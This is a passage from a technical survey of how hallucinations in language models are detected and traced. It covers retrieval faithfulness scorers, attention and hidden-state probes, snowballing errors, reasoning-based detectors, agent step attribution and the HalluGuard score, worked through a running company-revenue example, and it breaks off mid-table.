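With a 14-billion-parameter scorer, the gap had an AUROC of 0.745 on RAGTruth, better than the general entailment model but worse than MiniCheck or the judge. On RAGBench, the AUROC fell to 0.603. The scorer could often answer those questions from memory, so even a well-supported answer might have a small gap.

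How well the detector works depends on how the sentence scores are combined. When Bouke judged whole RAGTruth responses by their average gap, the AUROC was 0.736. Using the lowest gap of any sentence raised it to 0.814, because the many supported sentences no longer averaged out a single invented one.

The scorer can also remove one passage at a time and report the passage whose removal had the largest effect. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the reported passage fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. The method has trouble when the accounts give the same revenue figure twice, because removing either copy leaves the other.

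*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states instead of probabilities. It subtracts each token's hidden state without the documents from its hidden state with them, and trains a small neural network to recognise hallucinations from the difference. The detector also calculates how much of a token's change could have come through the earlier words of the answer, which matters when the answer repeats a fact. If a model correctly takes "$4.2m" from the accounts and repeats it two sentences later, removing the accounts may change the second mention little, because the model can still copy the first.

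On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, this method had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for individual tokens, depending on the model that supplied the hidden states. A probe that used only the hidden states with the documents present reached 0.88 to 0.89. For whole answers, the new method was about as good as the strongest alternative. These scores are not comparable with Bouke's, because they are for tokens instead of sentences and the detector was trained on thousands of human-annotated answers.

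### Attention to the text

Some detectors look for neglect in the model's attention. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure how much the model attends to the supplied text compared with its own answer so far. A model has many attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every earlier token. For one head, the lookback ratio is

average weight on the text / (average weight on the text + average weight on the answer so far)

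Both averages are per token, so a single ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the accounts have 1,000 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head puts 60% of its attention on the accounts and 40% on the answer. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.02, so the ratio is only 0.03, even though most of the attention went to the accounts. With the same split but 200 tokens written, the ratio would be 0.23.

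When the model generates the first token of its answer, it has no earlier answer tokens to attend to. *LEMON* (2026) therefore sets the average attention to the answer to 0, which makes the ratio 1 for every head that gives the text any attention. A one-token answer such as "French" would get the same ratio whether it was right or wrong.

Chuang and colleagues calculated the ratio for all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and trained a linear classifier on these ratios. On passages already marked as separate units, its AUROC was 0.91 for questions and 0.89 for summaries. When it was trained on one task and tested on the other, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85. But while a model is answering, nobody has marked where an error begins and ends. With fixed windows of eight tokens, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.87 on the task the classifier was trained on and only 0.66 on the other task.

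*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces each fragment of an answer to its likely sources and reports a similar pattern. Hallucinated fragments depended more on the model's own earlier output, while faithful ones depended more on the supplied text.

### Separating copying from memory

A low lookback ratio does not show what the model used instead of the given text. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure copying from the text and recall from memory separately.

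One detector uses an "external context score" to measure whether a model is copying from the text it was given. For each attention head, it averages the hidden states of the 10% of text tokens that the head attends to most. It then calculates the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the token the model is writing. A high similarity suggests that the attended information reached the answer.

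For memory, they look at the feed-forward layers, where researchers think models store much of what they learned in training. They convert the hidden state before and after each of these layers into next-word probabilities and measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two. If a late layer changes the leading prediction from "4.2" to "5.0", this parametric knowledge score will be high. The suspicion score is

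*s* = *α* × (sum of memory scores) − *β* × (sum of copying scores)

where *α* and *β* are positive weights, and the sums include only the layers and heads most closely linked to hallucination.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher copying scores on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones, and the late layers had higher memory scores on hallucinated responses. The detector had an AUROC of 0.733 on RAGTruth, and a version that works on longer pieces of text had an AUROC of 0.746.

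Much of that performance may come from recognising the task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712 without reading the answers, because 86% of the Llama-2-7B business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Within each task, the 0.733 version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 respectively.

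Other detectors built on internal signals had similar trouble. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained several on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, the overall AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.55. Furumai and colleagues avoided the shortcut between tasks by using only questions, but their result does not show that the detector would work on company accounts. Bouke reported results separately for each task, and a trained version of the removal method reached 0.74 to 0.80.

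A detector can also use internal signals from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated copying and memory scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and applied a classifier based on them to answers from GPT-4.1 mini. Like a probe on a second model, this works for closed models. But the scores describe how the small model processes the answer, so they cannot show whether GPT-4.1 mini ignored the text when writing it.

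### Does attention show that the model used the text?

A model can attend to the correct passage and still write something else, because attention is only one step in producing a word. Sun and colleagues examined RAGTruth responses in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated. In 77.5% of them, GPT-4o judged that the passage with the most attention was enough to reveal the error. This suggests that the model overlooked the relevant passage in only a minority of these errors, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model and relies on another model's judgement.

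To test cause and effect, Sun and colleagues substituted random noise for the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy text, and separately multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability the model assigned to faithful responses, and did so much more than altering nearby heads and layers. So these components do influence whether the model reproduces a faithful answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about what causes ordinary errors, because a tenfold increase is extreme and the responses were already faithful.

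They also tried the reverse, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers whenever the suspicion score passed a threshold. GPT-4o rated the new answers somewhat more truthful than the originals. This is better evidence that the same components contribute to natural errors.

An experiment in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that a signal can predict errors without causing them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one internal feature was consistently active just before the model invented numbers or times. Suppressing the feature did not stop the model from inventing numbers, but increasing it did. The feature may therefore inhibit such inventions, but usually too weakly to prevent them. The paper also warns that changing such features does not reduce hallucinations in every situation.

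*CausalGaze* (2026) likewise argues that passively observing attention mixes real dependencies with spurious ones. Its detector estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each attention link.

### When the text and the model's memory disagree

The supplied text can also be wrong when the model is right. Suppose Norvane was founded in 1987 and the accounts misprint the year as 1897. A detector that compares the answer with the accounts will accept 1897, which is false, and flag 1987, which is true.

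A faithfulness detector is working as intended when it gives either verdict, but whether its warning is useful depends on what the user asked for. Bang and colleagues note that when an input contradicts a well-known fact, someone has to decide whether following the instruction or being factually correct matters more for the application.

In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues counted information as a hallucination if the text given to the model did not mention it, even if it might be true. They did this because a model's stored knowledge can be out of date, and because applications that give models a text usually tell them not to add facts without a source. They gave additions that might be true an extra label so that researchers who want a more lenient test can exclude them.

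A detector needs a rule that specifies which source has authority over which claims, whether the model may add information from memory, and what the model should do when the text and its memory conflict. An entailment check that receives only the claim and the text has none of this information.

In the Norvane briefing, only the financial figures had to come from the accounts. The founding year could come from another source, so the detector should check 1987 against other evidence before warning the reader. But the model would have broken the instruction by giving $5.0m as the revenue in the accounts, even if the company later restated its revenue to that amount. The detector should flag the sentence and mention the restatement if it has a record of it.

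The model could also be told to report conflicts. It might then write, "The accounts give the founding year as 1897, but the company was founded in 1987." The detector should check the first half against the accounts and the second half against outside evidence. If it checked the whole sentence against the accounts, it would flag the model for pointing out the misprint.

### Finding the cause of the $5.0m

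An entailment check that finds the $4.2m revenue line in the accounts can flag the model's $5.0m figure, whether the model overlooked the line, overrode it or misread the accounts. To find out which of these happened, a developer can change the input and ask for the revenue again several times.

| Change to the input | If the model invented the figure | If it remembered a forecast | If it copied the budget |
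|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accounts | Figures vary, or it declines | Still $5.0m | Figures vary, or it declines |
| Change the budget to $5.5m | Figures vary | Still $5.0m | Changes to $5.5m |

Real outcomes may be more mixed than these. For example, a model that has strong associations with Norvane might repeat an invented figure. A model that overlooked the $4.2m and answered from memory would also keep writing $5.0m, as would one that processed the $4.2m and overrode it, so the tests can't tell the two apart. Measuring attention to the $4.2m line could help a little, but a model can attend to a figure without using it.

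## What changes when one error leads to others?

The model wrote "$5.0m" as Norvane's revenue, then used that figure to calculate growth of 25%, when the true growth was 5%. Suppose the accounts also list revenue of $3.5m from two years earlier, and the user asks for the growth over both years. The answer is 20% with the right revenue and 43% with the wrong one. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a detector that checks only for faulty reasoning will not flag the 43%.

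### How a false statement becomes a premise

A language model computes the probability of each token from everything that comes before it, including the part of the answer it has already written. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, a question *x* and a supplied text *c*,

P(answer) = P(*t*₁ | *x*, *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *x*, *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *x*, *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Once "$5.0m" is among the earlier tokens, it can shape the rest of the answer just as a figure from the accounts would.

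Training may make this worse. A model learns mostly from reference text, so the words before each prediction are usually sensible. When it answers a question, the earlier words are its own and may contain mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) consider it the likely reason models build on their errors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect through associations: a false premise, or a wrong answer repeated in the conversation, strengthens the link to the false outcome. If the user quotes the $5.0m back to the model, the model may become more likely to repeat it.

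A long answer can also contain several errors that have nothing to do with one another. If an answer takes 50 steps, and each step is independently right with a probability of 99%, the chance that it contains no error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Such answers contain 0.5 errors on average, and those with at least one error contain about 1.3.

In a cascade, one error raises the chance of the next. Suppose each step of a 50-step answer has a 1% chance of error until the first one occurs, and a 30% chance after that. The chance of an answer without errors is 61%, the same as if errors were independent, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 0.5 to 3.5, and answers with at least one error contain about nine on average. The share of flawless answers therefore can't be used to tell whether a model's errors are independent. Both calculations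 ignore the possibility that the model corrects a mistake.

### The snowballing experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models would defend a wrong answer with claims that they would otherwise reject. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. There were 500 questions of each kind:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (None had.)
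- Does a series of flights connect these two cities, given a list of 12 flights? (None did.)

Both models began their replies with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. But the prime and flight questions take several steps to solve, and theoretical results suggest that this type of network cannot complete those steps in the computation behind a single token, at least when the numbers and flight lists are large enough. The models therefore gave an answer before they could have worked it out, then wrote an explanation to match.

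GPT-4 incorrectly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave as its reason that 9,677 equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 answered that it was not. They use the term "snowballed hallucination" for a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier error but rejects when asked about it separately.

| Average over the three kinds of question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
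|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60% | 83% |
| False supporting claims that the model rejected separately | 67% | 87% |
| Wrong answers when told to think step by step first | 9% | 4% |

The averages conceal large differences. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invalid flight routes but only 37% of its false factorisations.

The error rates are a poor guide to general ability because all the questions of each kind had the same right answer. A model that tended to give the other answer would get most of them wrong. The recognition rates have a similar weakness, since they count only false claims, and a model that tended to reply "No" would score well without knowing the facts. GPT-4 caught 87% of its false claims, but the experiment does not show how many true claims it would also have rejected.

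Making the choice of words more random did not help. Telling the models to think step by step removed most of the errors, but those that remained still tended to snowball. GPT-4 made 58 errors when it reasoned first, and 55 of them involved a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. The published average for ChatGPT is 44%, but that gives equal weight to the flight task, which had 139 errors, and the prime-number task, which had two. Pooling the errors gives 123 out of 141, or 87%. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then included the nonexistent third flight in a possible route.

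Models trained to reason at length before they answer are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word. Zhang and colleagues suggested training on examples in which a wrong solution comes before its correction, and some developers have since done something similar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes training data for reasoning models that contains errors followed by backtracking.

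How well this works is less clear. The same survey cites research which found that reasoning models tended to amplify errors in their reasoning rather than correct them. The survey covers papers only up to June 2025, so it can't show whether this holds for 2026 models. On the scientist questions from Hu and colleagues, some newer models still give answers that conflict with facts they can state separately. But misleading associations seem to cause those errors, so the result doesn't show how newer models behave after making a mistake.

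### Why the later errors look sound

Suppose a model writes that revenue rose from $4.0m to $5.0m, then gives "25%" a probability of 97%. If it had written $4.2m instead of $5.0m, it would probably have given "5%" much the same probability. A detector based on token probability would give both percentages a low suspicion score, because the probability measures how well each one fits the words before it. A check for contradictions within the answer would also pass both.

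When a detector resamples the answer, its result depends on where the resampling starts. Suppose it has the model write the whole briefing ten more times. Six versions give revenue of $4.2m and growth of 5%, and four give $5.0m and 25%. The semantic entropy is 0.67 nats for each figure, so both look doubtful. If the detector instead keeps the text up to "$5.0m" and resamples only what follows, all ten continuations may give growth of 25%. The entropy for growth is then 0, so that figure no longer looks doubtful.

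Adding the two scores of 0.67 would overstate the uncertainty, because the revenue determines the growth. For revenue *R* and growth *G*, the joint entropy is

*H*(*R*, *G*) = *H*(*R*) + *H*(*G*) − *I*(*R*; *G*)

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount of uncertainty that the two share. Here it is 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.67 = 0.67. Two figures in the briefing are doubtful, but settling the revenue would settle both.

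A cascade of errors can be as hard to catch as a single error. If a detector had an independent 80% chance of catching each of three false statements, it would catch at least one of them 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). But if the second and third follow correctly from the first, and the detector can recognise only the first, the chance is still 80%.

A single score for the whole briefing also wouldn't show which figures depend on the revenue. A reader who corrects the revenue but leaves the growth figure unchanged will still have a wrong briefing.

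### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It usually makes answers more accurate, and it gives a detector much more text to examine. It can also make the remaining errors harder to detect.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, first measured how reasoning affects hallucination detection on multiple-choice questions. On a set of science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, from 67% to 88%. The model's entropy over the answer options fell by 93%, and the AUROC of a detector based on the options' probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70. This is probably because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes its final choice. The probability of that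 choice then mostly reflects how well it matches the reasoning, which may be wrong.

Part of the fall may have a different cause. Reasoning cut the share of wrong answers from 33% to 12%, and the errors it eliminated may have been the easier ones to detect, as happens when models grow larger.

In some individual cases, though, the evidence clearly changed. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model that reasoned before answering wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its answer was wrong, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Resampling still gave some sign of the error, because the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

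Cheng and colleagues then compared eight detectors with and without reasoning, using four open models, four datasets, three ways of prompting for reasoning and two ways of grading answers. AUROC was lower with reasoning in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%), though this count doesn't measure how far it fell. They conclude that reasoning harms self-evaluation most and does less harm to methods that compare samples. A version of SelfCheckGPT that asks a model to judge the samples did worse in 68 of its 96 combinations. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of several samples vary, did worse in 48. But a score based on attention did worse in only 41, so the type of detector doesn't fully predict the effect.

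### Using the reasoning as evidence

A detector can also examine the reasoning behind an answer. In an example from *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), three of four sampled responses give the answer "New York City" but reach it through different and often inaccurate reasoning. A detector that compared only the answers would find them mostly consistent.

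Their detector, RACE, starts from the same entropy formula as the revenue example, with the reasoning and the answer as the two quantities. A small model first reduces each reasoning trace to the steps needed for the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how often other samples contradict the steps of the main reasoning;
- how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning;
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers;
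- what share of the names and other entities in the full reasoning is missing from the shortened version, as a sign of speculation.

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on six reasoning models and four question-answering datasets, with five extra samples per question. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and it beat the other detectors in all but one of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement over SINdex, a method that compares only the answers, was often modest. For QwQ-32B on questions that require several facts, RACE scored 0.81 and SINdex 0.78. Much of the evidence came from contradictions between reasoning traces, and for one model that score alone did as well as all four scores combined.

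Generating and checking the samples took 49% longer than producing one answer. Most of the extra time went on the samples themselves.

Shortening the reasoning mattered. When Wang and colleagues added a comparison of the full traces to SINdex, the AUROC usually fell, because models write many exploratory remarks that differ from sample to sample without affecting the answer. Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in *Reasoning Denoiser*. They divide unhelpful steps into irrelevant ones and repetitive ones, whose content a later step covers again.

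To find these steps, they measure how much attention the last token of the answer pays to each step. In Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the average was 0.0065 for informative steps, 0.0033 for repetitive ones and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones. They use these attention scores to train a small network that places informative steps close together and scatters the others. For a new answer, the method discards the steps that lie furthest from their neighbours and passes the rest to an ordinary detector. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA:

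| Detector | Full reasoning | Filtered reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Probe trained without labels | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Stated certainty | 0.50 | 0.61 |

In a test with the labelled probe, performance peaked when the filter removed 70% of the steps. Removing steps at random made all four detectors worse, so the choice of steps matters as well as the length.

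With the unlabelled probe, the method beat RACE in seven of eight comparisons. It needs only one answer from the tested model but, unlike RACE, also needs access to that model's hidden states. HalluGuard, a detector with a formula for how errors grow during reasoning, scored only 0.51 to 0.58 in the same comparisons.

RACE and Reasoning Denoiser both judge the final answer, so neither identifies the step that went wrong. Reasoning Denoiser may even filter out that step. When several steps say much the same thing, the later ones tend to be more useful for judging the answer, and Fang and colleagues treat the earlier ones as redundant. If the model misreads the revenue in its second step and repeats the figure in its tenth, the filter may keep only the tenth. RACE has a different weakness. If every sample starts from the same false revenue and reasons correctly from it, the traces agree with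 one another and the answer follows from each, so at least three of the four scores will be low.

### Checking while the model writes

The best time to catch the incorrect $5.0m figure is before the model calculates anything from it. Methods that extract claims and search for evidence are usually too slow for this, since a single sentence can contain many claims and each may need several searches. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) uses a probe that scores each token as the model produces it.

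The probe looks for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence. For token *i* with hidden state *h*ᵢ, the probe calculates

*p*ᵢ = *σ*(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *σ* converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The score of an entity is the highest *p*ᵢ of any of its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

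To train the probe, Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to label the entities in them. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A second version, which adds small trainable components to the language model, reached 0.90 but can slightly change what the model writes. Although trained to find invented entities, the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems.

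The AUROCs measure agreement with labels that contain errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When the researchers inserted known errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

As a proof of concept, they also had the system decline to answer when the probe's score was high. This could stop a cascade at its first error, but false alarms accumulate over a long answer, as errors do. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct entities, independently of one another, it will interrupt 39% of flawless answers with 50 entities (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A threshold that works for one-sentence answers may be far too sensitive for a long report. The system could pause and look up the flagged entity instead of ending the answer.

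A detector is also more useful if it catches the first error. If it stops the model at the false revenue of "$5.0m", the model never writes the 25% growth figure. If it misses the revenue and stops the model at "25%", the reader still has the false revenue, and a second attempt from that point will probably produce the same growth figure.

### Finding the first faulty step

Cascading errors can do more damage when the model is an agent, a system that plans a task, calls tools such as search engines or databases, reads the results and decides what to do next. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent misidentifies three regions in its plan and passes them to a Python program. The program runs, but the final answer is wrong.

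Liu and colleagues define the responsible step by asking what would have happened without it. Take an agent's run with a wrong final answer, replace step *t* with a correct version, and let the agent continue from there. If the final answer becomes right, correcting step *t* was enough. The responsible step is

*t** = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* makes the final answer right

Suppose an agent preparing the Norvane briefing reads the revenue in step 3, calculates the growth in step 5 and writes the summary in step 6. If the final answer gives only the growth, correcting either the revenue in step 3 or the growth in step 5 would repair it, so the rule picks step 3, the earlier of the two.

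This rule is for labelling test cases, because it requires the correct answer. While a model is answering, a detector could replace a step with an alternative and check whether the outcome changes. That would show whether the outcome depends on the step, but not which version of the step is right.

The AgentHallu benchmark contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps. Of these, 443 end in a hallucinated answer. Liu and colleagues asked 13 language models to judge whether each run contained a hallucination and to identify the responsible step. The table shows how often three of the models picked the right step:

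| Type of first error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4% | 31.3% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 26.8% | 30.5% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 57.6% | 44.9% |
| Incorrect message from the user | 50.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| All types | 41.1% | 32.7% | 33.4% |

Gemini had the best overall result of the 13 models. Random choice would have found the right step 8.7% of the time. Longer runs were harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

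The models had trouble even deciding whether a run contained a hallucination. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for flagging every run.

Errors in tool use, which include calling the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input and failing to call one at all, were especially hard to locate. One possible reason is that a tool can return an accurate answer to the wrong question. If an agent looks up Norvane under another company's registration number, the register returns an accurate record of that other company. To catch the error, the detector has to compare the number with the company the user asked about.

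These percentages probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues wanted difficult cases, so they left out runs with fewer than three steps and runs on which four judge models all agreed. The judges also date from 2025. But the task is hard for people too. Annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases, compared with 98.9% for whether there was a hallucination. They also worked from suggestions written by language models, which may have influenced the final labels.

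### Withdrawing what follows

Even a detector that finds the first error has to deal with everything the model built on it. For this, it needs a separate verdict on each step and a record of which claims depend on which. The record for the Norvane briefing could look like this:

| Claim | Depends on | As written | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue | Accounts | $5.0m | $4.2m |
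| Previous year's revenue | Accounts | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Growth last year | The two revenues above | 25% | 5% |
| Growth over two years | Last year's revenue and the earlier $3.5m | 43% | 20% |
| Revenue is rising | Growth last year | True | True |

When a claim depends on others, the detector should check both whether it follows from them and whether they are correct. The 25% follows from its premises, but one of them, the $5.0m, is wrong. When the detector rejects the $5.0m, it should also withdraw every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims, but keep the previous year's revenue, which does not.

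A withdrawn claim can still be true. The last row of the table, for example, relies on the wrong growth figure but is true because revenue rose in either case. The system should work out the dependent claims again from the corrected revenue and restore those that still hold.

The record can be wrong, because a model may produce its reasons after its answer, even when it presents them as the basis for that answer. In the prime-number example, GPT-4 wrote "No", meaning "not prime", before it gave the factorisation, so it probably produced the factorisation to fit, although it looks like the reason for the answer. If the detector rejected only the factorisation and asked for a new explanation, the model might invent another one to support the same answer. The system should also withdraw the "No" and start again from the question.

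If the detector wrongly traces the 25% to the previous year's revenue, the system will replace a correct figure and keep the false one. With accuracy of around 41% on difficult runs, a model's choice of the first faulty step is more useful for deciding what to check first than for correcting the answer automatically.

The system also has to withdraw a false claim before an agent acts on it. An agent can rewrite a draft, but once it has emailed an investor that revenue grew by 25%, it can't take the email back. Before the agent sends the email, the system should check the growth figure and the revenue it depends on, even if it checks the rest of the briefing later.

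## Can one score cover every source?

A detector checking the Norvane briefing needs the company register for the claim about Anna Lindqvist, a biography for the one about Paul Moreau, the accounts for the revenue, and a record of which claims depend on which for the growth. A single score that rose for all four errors would be much easier to use. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose one in *HalluGuard*. They divide hallucinations into data-driven errors, which come from flawed or missing knowledge, and reasoning-driven errors, which arise and grow while the model writes. They designed the score to detect both.

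### Splitting an error in two

The theory treats each answer as a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together. If the model answered the same question many times, the points would have an average, and Zeng and colleagues use it to divide the error:

distance(correct, given) ≤ distance(correct, average) + distance(average, given)

Here "correct" is the right answer, "given" is the answer the user receives, and "average" is the average of the answers the model might give. The data-driven part is the distance from the correct answer to the average, and the reasoning-driven part is the distance from the average to the given answer.

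Suppose an answer's position is the revenue it states, in millions of dollars, so the correct answer is at 4.2. If the model writes $5.0m every time, its average is 5.0 and the whole error of 0.8 is data-driven. If it writes $5.0m half the time and $3.4m the other half, each answer is still off by 0.8, but the average is 4.2, so the whole error is reasoning-driven.

This is the triangle inequality, which holds because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. It holds for any third point, so it can't show that the two distances have different causes. The sum can also be large when the answer is right. If the model almost always writes $5.0m but this time writes the correct $4.2m, the error is 0 and each distance is about 0.8.

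The inequality really separates errors that the model repeats from errors that vary. That often differs from the split between bad knowledge and bad reasoning:

| Error | Cause | Where most of the error falls |
|---|---|---|
| "Lindqvist" every time | Outdated knowledge | Data-driven part |
| "French" every time | Spurious correlation | Data-driven part |
| $5.0m from memory every time, despite the accounts | Context neglect | Data-driven part |
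| 25% every time, from the wrong revenue | Error cascade | Data-driven part |
| Guesses scattered evenly around the right founding year | Missing knowledge | Reasoning-driven part |

If the labels are meant to identify causes, they are swapped in the last two rows. The growth figure is wrong because of an earlier step in the answer, but it counts as data-driven because the model repeats it. The model never learned the founding year, yet that error counts as reasoning-driven because the model's guesses vary.

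Zeng and colleagues give an example of how a data-driven error can turn into a reasoning-driven one. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he has $72 left. The model converts four weeks to 40 days, correctly multiplies 40 by $3, and ends up with $108. The researchers describe a slight rise in the data-driven signal at "40 days" and a growing reasoning-driven share after that. But the model may well have learned how long a week is and made a slip in this answer.

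### From the inequality to a score

A detector can't measure the distance to the correct answer, because it doesn't have the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit for each part. For the data-driven part, the limit is

(1 + *a* × log *S* + *k* × *m* / *g*) × *d*

where *d* is the distance from the correct answer to the nearest one the model can reach, *S* grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt, *m* measures the mismatch between the model's training and the task, and *g* is the strength of the information in the model that is relevant to the task. The constants *a* and *k* depend on the task and the model.

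The proof assumes that the model's average answer is a projection of the correct answer onto the answers the model can produce, which makes it close to the best the model can do. This assumption fits the Lindqvist error poorly, because the model could easily write her successor's name but has learned an older fact.

For the reasoning-driven part, the limit is

*N* × exp(−*Nε*² / *C*) × *α* × (exp(*βT*) − 1)

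where *N* is the number of sampled answers, *ε* is an error tolerance, *T* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *β* is the rate at which a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows with each token. *C* and *α* are constants. The last factor is the growth term. If *β* is 0.01, it is 1.7 after 100 tokens and 6.4 after 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

Exponential growth is a reasonable way to model a cascade, but the formula has some odd consequences. The limit shrinks towards 0 as *N* grows, even though drawing more samples can't change the answer the user already has. And if disturbances don't grow (*β* = 0), the limit is 0, which would mean every answer is the same, but a model that picks its words at random can still give different answers.

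Calculating these limits for a large model would take too long, so the actual score uses three substitutes:

*s* = det(*M*) + log *σ* − log *κ*²

In the theory, *M* is a neural tangent kernel, which compares how a change in the model's parameters would affect its output for different inputs. In practice, *M* is a table of similarities between ten sampled answers, which HalluGuard builds from their hidden states. The determinant, det(*M*), is the product of the table's eigenvalues, which measure how far the hidden states spread in different directions. *κ* is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and *σ* is the most that any single step can magnify a disturbance.

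Zeng and colleagues interpret a large determinant as a sign that the model represents the task well, a large *σ* as a sign that errors grow, and a large *κ* as a sign of instability. A large *σ* and a large *κ* would then both mean more risk, but the score rises with *σ* and falls with *κ*. Suppose answers A and B have the same determinant. A has a log *σ* of 2 and a log *κ*² of 3, while B has 0 and 1. They get the same score, even though A is worse on both measures.

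The determinant's effect on the estimated error is also unclear. In the main text, the error falls as the determinant rises, but in the corresponding appendix theorem, the two rise together. Either way, at least one of the three terms counteracts the others.

The score makes more sense as a measure of how much the samples vary. If all ten hidden states are identical and have length 1, *M* has one eigenvalue of about 10 and nine of 0.001, a small constant that HalluGuard adds to keep the calculation stable. The determinant is then almost 0 and log *κ*² is 18.4. If the ten hidden states have nothing in common, every eigenvalue and the determinant are about 1, and log *κ*² is about 0. With the same *σ*, the score is about 19 points higher for the unrelated answers.

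HalluGuard also passes the hidden states through small trained layers, so its real scores will differ from these. But the calculation suggests that all three terms could rise with the suspicion of hallucination if the score mainly measures variation between samples, as EigenScore does. HalluGuard would then, like other such methods, also be weak at detecting errors that the model repeats.

Every term in the formula comes from the model and the question, so none changes when Lindqvist leaves. No term compares the answer with the accounts either, so the score may respond to context neglect only if some sampled answers include the $4.2m and others omit it.

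Zeng and colleagues argue, in slides presenting the method, that a detector should identify the mechanism of a failure as well as the error. A sum can't do that, because different combinations of terms can give the same total. Reporting the terms separately would help only if each term corresponded to a cause.

### How well does the score work?

A score can work in practice even if the theory behind it is weak. Zeng and colleagues tested their score on ten benchmarks with nine models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, and compared it with 11 other detectors. They report best AUROCs of 0.846 on RAGTruth, 0.818 on MATH-500 (a set of math problems), and 0.771 on TruthfulQA.

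These AUROCs depend on labels from ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, or accept a sentence in which only the crucial number is wrong. Zeng and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers. These are the AUROCs on RAGTruth for QwQ-32B, the model with the best result:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Labels from a language model |
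|---|---|---|
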